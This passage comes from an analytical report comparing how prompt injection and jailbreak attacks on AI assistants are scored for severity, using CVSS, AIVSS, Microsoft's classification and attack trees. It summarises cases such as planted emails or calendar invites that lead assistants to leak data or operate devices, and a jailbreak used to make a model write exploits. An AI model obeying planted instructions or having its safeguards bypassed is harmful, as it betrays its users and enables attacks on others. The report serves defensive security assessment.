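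The methods also differ in how far they follow an attack's consequences. One of FIRST's examples is a web server that reveals the administrator's password to anyone who sends it a certain request. The attacker might use the password to take over the server, but the analyst doesn't know whether the attacker can reach a login page, so only the disclosure counts, and the score is 7.5. NVD chose the same metric values for EchoLeak. Nassi and colleagues also count what an attacker might do next, so they rate an open window as a safety risk because a burglar might climb through it.

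Another difference is that CVSS is based on the assumption that a product stays the same. Entries in the CVE catalogue normally list the affected versions, so a company can check whether it has one. For Copilot, the GCVE entry has a dash instead of a version number, and the product is marked as exclusively hosted, meaning it runs only on Microsoft's servers. Customers can't look up whether they are affected, and they can't install a fix themselves.

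A constant base score is also hard to justify, because a new model or filter can suddenly make the same attack easier or harder.

### What a fix means

Prompt injection may differ most from conventional software vulnerabilities in what happens after someone reports a flaw. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that experienced security staff often misunderstand prompt injection because it resembles a problem they know well.

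In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, such as a search box. If the site's code pastes this text into a command, the database runs the attacker's commands too. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database cannot treat it as one.

Memory flaws have a similar remedy. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than the reserved space can hold, and the excess can end up where the computer looks for instructions. David C's example of the remedy is an ARM processor feature that tags memory by purpose and enforces the separation.

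A language model has no boundary between commands and data. David C accepts that marking outside text as data can make attacks harder, but thinks prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be". He advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can always trick it into misusing its privileges.

This affects how much a security team can learn from a score. After patching an ordinary flaw, the team can close the ticket. A patch for a prompt injection blocks the published wording, but a different wording may still work. If an analyst raises attack complexity to high because attackers must now get past a filter, the score for the email theft drops from 6.5 to 5.3. It drops by the same amount whether the filter stops half of the attacks or nearly all of them.

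However, conventional vulnerabilities can also remain a threat long after a complete fix exists, which makes the contrast with prompt injection somewhat less sharp. Parameterised queries existed long before most websites used them. By David C's account, SQL injection is nearly 30 years old, peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches. Memory flaws also keep appearing, even though each one can be patched.

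Developers can also prevent particular outcomes completely without fixing the model. David C recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level, a rule that came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, an assistant that has just read a stranger's email couldn't open the windows, however the email was worded. The assistant would be less useful, since the user may want it to act on the email. But the rule would prevent the windows from being opened as reliably as a parameterised query prevents SQL injection, and a TARA could show this improvement more easily than a single CVSS score because it rates outcomes separately.

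### Fifty-six attacks under four scoring systems

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested whether existing vulnerability scoring systems can tell attacks on language models apart. They chose 56 attacks from the research literature, eight from each of seven types, including prompt injection, jailbreaks and data poisoning. They scored each attack with CVSS, SSVC, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating. DREAD averages five ratings out of 10, including ratings for damage and reproducibility. The OWASP Risk Rating, which comes from web security, combines likelihood and impact using more than a dozen factors.

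GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI did the scoring. Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged the results and checked the reasoning. They then measured how much each factor varied within each type of attack, on the grounds that a factor with the same value everywhere can't help anyone set priorities.

Many factors hardly varied between attacks. In CVSS, the attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks. In SSVC, 53 had a proof of concept. DREAD's damage rating had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a share of the mean) below 10% in five of the seven attack types. Of the DREAD factors, reproducibility varied most, at 17.64% for one group of jailbreaks and 21.06% for prompt injection. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the existing systems are inadequate for these attacks and that new ones should account for success rates.

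The scores for the indirect prompt injection by Greshake and colleagues show how much the choice of system matters:

| System | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | 5.9 | Medium |
| DREAD | 7.4 | High |
| OWASP Risk Rating | 3.8 | High |
| SSVC | None | Immediate |

This is the attack in the set that most resembles EchoLeak. Its CVSS score is lower than both of EchoLeak's scores because the AI raters rated its complexity as high and marked it as requiring user interaction.

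The broader conclusion doesn't follow from the data, though. Scores may vary little within a factor because the attacks are alike in that respect. Attacks on an online model do come over a network, and 13 of the 14 threats in the Gemini study do take about the same effort. Conventional vulnerabilities also have similar scores on some factors. In the data that Jafarikhah and colleagues used, about 73% have a network attack vector and 84% have low complexity. Mansour Bahar and Wazan had no comparison group of conventional vulnerabilities, so they can't show that CVSS separates those any better.

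The final scores also vary more than you would expect from the individual factors. The CVSS scores of the eight prompt injections range from 5.9 (medium) to 9.3 (critical), with a coefficient of variation of about 15%.

A more serious weakness is how the study produced its scores. When GPT-4o gave two jailbreaks identical ratings, the researchers asked it for distinct ones, and it changed three ratings. That was an odd request in a study of whether scores differ. When a model's answers looked wrong, the researchers also questioned it until it revised them, so the ratings partly reflect the researchers' opinions.

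Some of the arithmetic is wrong as well. Two jailbreaks with identical values in all eight CVSS metrics are scored 7.5 and 7.1, but the formula gives 7.5 for both. Three other jailbreak scores are too high: two should be 5.8 instead of 7.2, and one should be 3.7 instead of 5.4. The eight printed reproducibility ratings for prompt injection give a variation of about 15% rather than the reported 21.06%.

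Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their AI raters against published assessments of nine conventional software vulnerabilities. The raters matched all the CVSS values for seven of the nine, but all the SSVC values for only one. The vulnerabilities dated from 2014 to 2019, so the published CVSS scores may have been in the raters' training data.

### How far raters agree

Jafarikhah and colleagues avoided that last problem by leaving out the identifiers, which the models could have used to recall published scores. They gave GPT-4o and five newer models descriptions of more than 31,000 ordinary software vulnerabilities, then compared the answers with the published values and with a baseline that always picks the most common value.

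| CVSS metric | GPT-5 accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Attack complexity | 84.7% | 83.9% |
| User interaction | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Scope | 76.7% | 67.8% |
| Privileges required | 71.6% | 49.5% |
| Confidentiality | 76.1% | 45.4% |

GPT-5 was the best model overall, but it barely beat the baseline on attack complexity. It also got scope wrong in nearly a quarter of cases, and scope caused most of the gap between EchoLeak's two scores. The models tended to misjudge the same flaws, so combining their answers helped only slightly. Averaging three models, as Mansour Bahar and Wazan did, therefore removes less error than one might hope.

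This study doesn't cover attacks on AI systems, and its models are more than a year old, so newer ones may do better. But part of the problem is that the descriptions often omit facts a rater needs. EchoLeak's official description is a single sentence. It doesn't mention that the attack starts with an email or that the user has to ask a question, so a rater who relied on it would have little reason to rate user interaction as "required".

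Human experts are inconsistent too. Jafarikhah and colleagues cite a study by Wunder and colleagues in which 68% of participants changed their CVSS ratings when they assessed the same vulnerabilities again. Participants had particular trouble with attack vector and privileges required. The vulnerabilities were ordinary software flaws, for which raters have years of examples and official guidance. Raters are unlikely to agree more about assistants, where they first have to decide whether asking a routine question counts as user interaction and whether someone's inbox is part of the assistant.

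Comparing the scores for the email theft and the spyware exploit, 7.4 and 7.8, calls for caution because the 0.4-point gap is much smaller than the 1.8-point gap between two professional assessments of EchoLeak.

### Are assistants more exposed to prompts than to memory exploits?

Nassi and colleagues believe that, as of early 2025, applications built on language models were more susceptible to promptware than to traditional memory-safety exploits, such as buffer overflows. The claim supports their argument that the industry had its priorities wrong, but they present it only as a belief, and their study does not rate any conventional vulnerabilities.

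The claim is plausible if "susceptible" means that an attack takes less effort. The researchers took control of a phone's camera with a sentence in a calendar invitation, while an exploit like FORCEDENTRY takes a team of specialists to develop. In the ratings above, the email theft also scores higher for practicality (2.5) than developing the exploit does (1.0).

That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because FORCEDENTRY is an extreme case. Many memory flaws are far easier to exploit, especially in software without modern protections. FORCEDENTRY was also a flaw in a phone's operating system, not in an assistant. Pegasus is the Gemini study's example of the hardest level on its equipment scale, so an exploit of this kind scores 0 on that scale regardless of its other features.

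If "susceptible" means that attackers succeed more often in practice, the evidence is even weaker. The Gemini attacks were demonstrations on the researchers' own accounts, and CISA recorded no exploitation of EchoLeak. Spyware companies, by contrast, have used memory exploits against journalists and activists for years. Prompt injection may have overtaken memory exploits since then, or may later, but a practicality score can't show whether it has.

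A fair test would start with the memory-safety flaws reported in the same three Gemini products and in the apps the assistant can launch. Several analysts would rate these flaws and the 14 promptware threats on the same factors, once for the person who discovers an attack and once for someone who repeats it. They would also have to record how long each weakness stayed open, because a memory flaw that takes months to exploit but remains on millions of old phones could expose more people than an easy prompt that Google blocks for everyone within a week.

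## Severity scales built for AI systems

CVSS scores reflect little of what an assistant can do once an attacker controls it, such as sending emails or remembering an instruction for months. Several organisations have therefore written scales for AI systems. The most detailed starts from CVSS and adds points for the assistant's abilities. Others use labels instead of scores, or rate jailbreaks instead of attacks on the user.

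### AIVSS: extra points for what an agent can do

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common web security flaws, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). AIVSS scores flaws in AI agents, which plan and act through tools with some independence. Organisations that run agents can use the scores to decide, for example, which agents need more testing before release. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8, which still seems to be the latest, on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

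The analyst first gives the flaw a CVSS 4.0 base score. OWASP rules out version 3.1 because its metrics aren't directly comparable. The analyst then scores ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Factor | What scores 1 |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent acts in live or critical systems without human approval |
| Tools | It has broad, powerful tools, such as control of databases or cloud services |
| Language | Plain-language prompts directly drive its plans and tool use |
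| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Its behaviour varies a lot, and its guardrails are weak |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | It has long-term memory across sessions |
| Identity | It can take on other roles or cross between customers' accounts |
| Multi-agent | It coordinates with other agents in complex ways |
| Self-modification | It can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

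The score is

$$\left[C + (10-C) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T\right] \times M$$

where $C$ is the CVSS score and $F$ is the sum of the ten factors. The threat multiplier $T$ is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown a working exploit, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor $M$ is 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation and 0.67 for strong mitigation.

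In the tool-misuse example, an attacker gives malicious instructions to an internet-facing agent, which then uses its code-generation tools to infect a company's internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4. Persistence and self-modification score 0.5 and the other eight factors score 1, so the sum is 9. With a working exploit and no mitigation, the result is

$$9.4 + 0.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.97 \approx 9.92$$

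which rounds to 9.9. The agent's abilities add only half a point because the flaw was already close to the maximum.

### How a 2.1 becomes a 7.1

The ten factors matter much more when the CVSS score is low. In another example, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1 and the factors add up to 6.5:

$$2.1 + 7.9 \times 0.65 \times 0.97 \approx 7.08$$

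The flaw's severity rises from low to high. OWASP treats such a large increase as a sign that the danger comes mainly from how the organisation has set up the agent, and recommends restricting the agent instead of concentrating on the flaw. For instance, if the assistant had no memory and needed a person's approval for every action, the factors would add up to 5 and the score would be 5.9, which is medium.

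The CVSS score of 2.1 is probably too low, though. The example marks the attack as needing active user interaction because the attacker has to talk to the assistant, but CVSS counts only interaction by people other than the attacker. The high rating is also borderline, since lowering any factor by half a point would reduce the score to 6.7, which is medium.

A more general problem is that the formula pushes scores for powerful agents close together. The table below assumes a working exploit and no mitigation:

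| Sum of factors | CVSS 2.0 | CVSS 5.0 | CVSS 9.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| 6.5 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| 9 | 9.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |

Even a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.0 is critical in an agent whose factors add up to 9. The project's ten examples show the same effect. CVSS rates one low, three medium, three high and three critical, while AIVSS rates three high and seven critical. The AIVSS labels would therefore be less useful than the CVSS labels to a team deciding what to fix first.

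AIVSS also shrinks disagreements between analysts. Two analysts' CVSS scores for EchoLeak differed by 1.8 points. If they agreed that the factors added up to 6.5, their AIVSS scores would differ by about 0.7. But real differences between flaws shrink by the same proportion.

Analysts may also disagree about the factors, because the definitions describe the agent while the examples often score a factor's relevance to the attack. In an example about missing logs, language and context both score 0 because the logging failure is a defect in the code. An analyst who followed the definitions might score both at 1 if the agent takes plain-language instructions and uses broad context. That would raise the result from 8.3 (high) to 9.2 (critical).

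AIVSS also doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds. Its closest factor, non-determinism, measures how much the agent's behaviour varies. An agent that obeys planted text every time could therefore score lower on this factor than one that obeys it occasionally, even though the first is easier to exploit.

### Ordinal scores and a floor under mitigation

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so a step from 5 to 6 isn't the same increase in harm as a step from 9 to 10. It tells teams not to average scores and to treat two scores in the same severity band as equivalent. It also says AIVSS scores aren't directly comparable with CVSS base scores, even though both use the same bands. A prompt injection with an AIVSS score of 7.1 therefore isn't necessarily as serious as a web server flaw with a CVSS score of 7.1.

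The warning about averages also applies to the formula, because $F/10$ is the mean of ten ordinal scores. In the formula, for example, giving an agent long-term memory adds as much risk as letting it act without approval. The Gemini study's practicality score has the same weakness.

The mitigation factor can't go below 0.67, so a flaw that would otherwise score 10 still scores 6.7 with strong mitigation. OWASP argues that no defence can remove all the risk from an agent that behaves unpredictably. It calls the 0.67 minimum provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work.

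The minimum score of 6.7 has some mathematical support. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev of NIST, who sits on the AIVSS review board, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. But some defences, such as reducing an assistant's privileges after it reads a stranger's email, don't have to recognise the prompt. The minimum seems too high for an attack that these defences block, even if it is sensible for one that only has to get past a filter.

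The rules for claiming mitigation are stricter than the Gemini study's. To count as strong, a mitigation must be validated and consistently enforceable under real conditions. The study's five defences had not been tested together, so they would count as partial at best. Partial mitigation would lower the tool-misuse score from 9.9 to 8.2, which is still high, whereas the study's re-rating lowered every threat to medium or below.

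### Microsoft rates what the attacker gains

Microsoft triages the flaws that researchers report in its AI products using a simpler classification with two categories of security flaw. Inference manipulation covers attacks that change a model's response without changing the model, either by injecting instructions or by altering an input, such as an image, so that the model misreads it. Inferential information disclosure covers attacks that use the model's answers to infer secrets.

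A prompt injection that needs no user interaction is critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf. If the user has to click something, the severity is "important", one level lower. Attacks that only influence the model's output are listed separately.

For information disclosure, severity depends on how confidential the information is. Stealing a highly confidential model is rated critical, reconstructing a confidential training record is rated important, and inferring only that such a record was in the training data is rated moderate.

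Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* introduced a third category, model manipulation, for attacks that tamper with a model or its data during training, which the current version of the classification doesn't include. The original version also treated extracting a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) as a vulnerability, but Microsoft no longer does.

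Ten of the Gemini study's 14 threats involve stealing data or acting on the user's behalf, so all ten could have the same severity. They would be important if asking about the week's meetings counts as user interaction, and critical if it doesn't. Microsoft's CVSS assessment of EchoLeak suggests that it doesn't, so deleting a random calendar event would probably be critical, as would stealing emails. In the TARA, the theft is also critical, but the deletion is a medium risk.

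The classification rates the access an attacker gains, not the outcome of one demonstration. An attacker who can delete an event may also be able to use other tools, so it makes sense to investigate both reports urgently. A user who wants to know which outcome to fear most would learn more from the TARA.

In a phishing attack, the assistant only displays a link, so the attack would probably count as influencing output, although the TARA rates it as a very high risk. Some toxic output, such as the promotion of self-harm, might instead count as a content issue. Microsoft classes content issues as in or out of scope for investigation but does not rate their severity.

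### Does prompt injection count as a vulnerability?

A severity scale only helps if the vendor accepts the report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI flaws.

Where policies mentioned a type of flaw, the treatment varied:

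| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failure of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These counts are small, and the 71% acceptance rate for prompt injection is based on only 14 mentions. Still, vendors seem more willing to accept a flaw when they define it by its result. The Gemini email theft is both a prompt injection and unauthorised access to data, so a researcher might do better to emphasise the stolen data.

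The most common reason vendors gave for excluding AI flaws was a lack of demonstrable impact, cited by eight vendors. Seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the results weren't reproducible. Poor reproducibility is a weak reason to exclude prompt injection, because an attack that usually fails can still succeed if the attacker keeps trying.

Piao and colleagues classed 46 vendors as proactive about AI flaws, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive. The restrictive group includes vendors with no reporting channel, so some of the 103 may not have deliberately rejected such reports. Among the 33 bug bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for conventional flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less. The policy data end in August 2025, and vendors were changing their rules quickly, so more of them may accept reports of AI flaws now.

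### Scoring jailbreaks by what they unlock

Jailbreaks need a different kind of rating because the person typing the prompt is usually the attacker, and the potential victims are other people. One of Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, is that they affect only the user's own session. That is true of the software, but the user could still use the answer to attack a hospital's network.

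In June 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity framework for jailbreaks, which it had worked on with the partners in its Glasswing programme. Resilient Cyber lists the four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes someone beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already allow.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much skill and how many retries it takes to turn it into an attack.
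- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can obtain the technique.

The first two criteria resemble a TARA's impact rating, and the other two resemble feasibility. But capability gain depends on what attackers can get elsewhere, a factor with no counterpart in the Gemini study. A stolen email does the same harm even if the attacker could have got it another way, but a jailbreak that reveals how to exploit a software flaw matters much less if the same information is available from any free model. The jailbreak's severity can therefore fall when another company releases a model, even if nobody fixes the jailbreak.

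The case that prompted the draft shows why this criterion matters. According to Resilient Cyber, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon reportedly bypassed its safeguards and got it to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic found in testing that several less capable models could do the same, so the bypass would score low on capability gain. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but comparing the model with its alternatives is still the right test.

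Ease of weaponisation takes reliability into account, which neither the Gemini study nor AIVSS does. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores higher than one that needs many retries. But the framework wouldn't work well for the Gemini attacks. Opening someone's shutters gives the attacker no new knowledge or skill, so the capability gain would be low however much the victim suffered.

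Resilient Cyber objects that the framework leaves out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. The article also questions whether AI companies should maintain a scale for rating their own models, and suggests AIVSS as the most natural place for it. Its author has a stake in that suggestion as a founding member of AIVSS, but AI companies do have a conflict of interest in rating their own models. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describes AI companies that listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings and decide alone when to update safeguards.

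Other groups have proposed similar scales. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, had proposed a rating modelled on CVSS. It covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match Anthropic's first three criteria. 0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score based partly on how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects and how easily an attacker can adapt it to other purposes. A jailbreak that achieves something trivial on ten models could score well for the number of models affected while offering almost no capability gain.

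### Attack trees for a healthcare assistant

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* is closer to a TARA than the other methods here. It is aimed at people who design such systems, and it assesses a model of a healthcare system in which an assistant answers questions using patients' records. The analysis starts from three possible attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking records and disrupting access. It assesses only the first in detail.

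Some branches of the attack tree for that goal are alternatives: an attacker could reach the assistant's prompts through either a hijacked account or a leaked access key. Other branches require several conditions at once. Poisoning a model, for example, requires access to its training data, scheduled retraining and weak filtering.

Each route gets a likelihood from 1 to 5, based on how much knowledge of medical procedures and how much technical skill it requires. The analyst uses the most plausible route and multiplies its likelihood by the impact:

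| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's data affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Prompt injection is the most plausible route to a misdiagnosis, with a likelihood of 4. Tampering with the model scores only 2 or 3, but this doesn't lower the overall rating, because an attacker would choose the easier route. To cause unauthorised procedures, the attacker usually also has to manipulate the software that assigns tasks, so the likelihood drops to 3. This method accounts for a serious obstacle better than the Gemini study's averaging does.

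The tree also shows how far a single defence can lower a score. If developers stopped prompt injection completely, an attacker could still alter messages between the user and the website, which has a likelihood of 3, so the misdiagnosis score would still be at least 15. If an insider could hijack a session, which has a likelihood of 4, the score would stay at 20. The Gemini study considers only planted text, so its residual ratings can't show that another route is still open.

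However, the likelihood of 4 for prompt injection may be too high. It assumes that an attacker needs only ordinary access to the system, but a malicious user with one account might be able to mislead the assistant only about their own care. To harm someone else, the attacker has to reach that person's session or plant text in a source it uses. The tree includes these steps, but the rating gives them little weight. The assessment also did not test any attacks on a working system, and it leaves validation by medical and security experts to future work.

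### The scales side by side

| | What it rates | Factors | How they combine | Treatment of defences | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini study's TARA | Threats to one user | Four kinds of harm, six of effort | Highest harm and mean effort, then a matrix | Rates effort again, assuming five defences work | 11 threats demonstrated, one team's ratings |
| AIVSS | Flaws in agents | CVSS, ten abilities, exploit maturity | Formula | Cuts the score by up to 33% | Public comments, with calibration to come |
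| Microsoft | Reported flaws in its AI products | Attacker's gain, user interaction, confidentiality of data | Lookup table | No separate rating | Company guideline |
| Healthcare assessment | Routes to an attacker's goal | Knowledge, technical skill, clinical harm | Likelihood of the most plausible route times impact | Left to future work | No attacks run, expert review planned |
| Anthropic's jailbreak draft | Ways round a model's safeguards | Capability gain, breadth, ease, discoverability | Four criteria | No separate criterion | Early draft |

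The Gemini study has the strongest evidence that its attacks work, but its ratings are no better tested than the others'. None of the five scales seems to have a published trial in which independent analysts rated the same attacks and compared their answers. No other assessment of an AI assistant published since August 2025 seems to use the automotive TARA, so nobody has shown how well the study's definitions work for another product.

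A company that uses several scales should keep their results separate. An AIVSS score already contains a CVSS score, so averaging the two would count the same flaw twice. Microsoft's label covers the access an attacker gains, while a TARA rating covers a particular outcome, so the two can differ without either being wrong. For a planted calendar invitation, Microsoft's label would help a developer decide how quickly to investigate, and the TARA rating would help them decide which actions need the user's confirmation.
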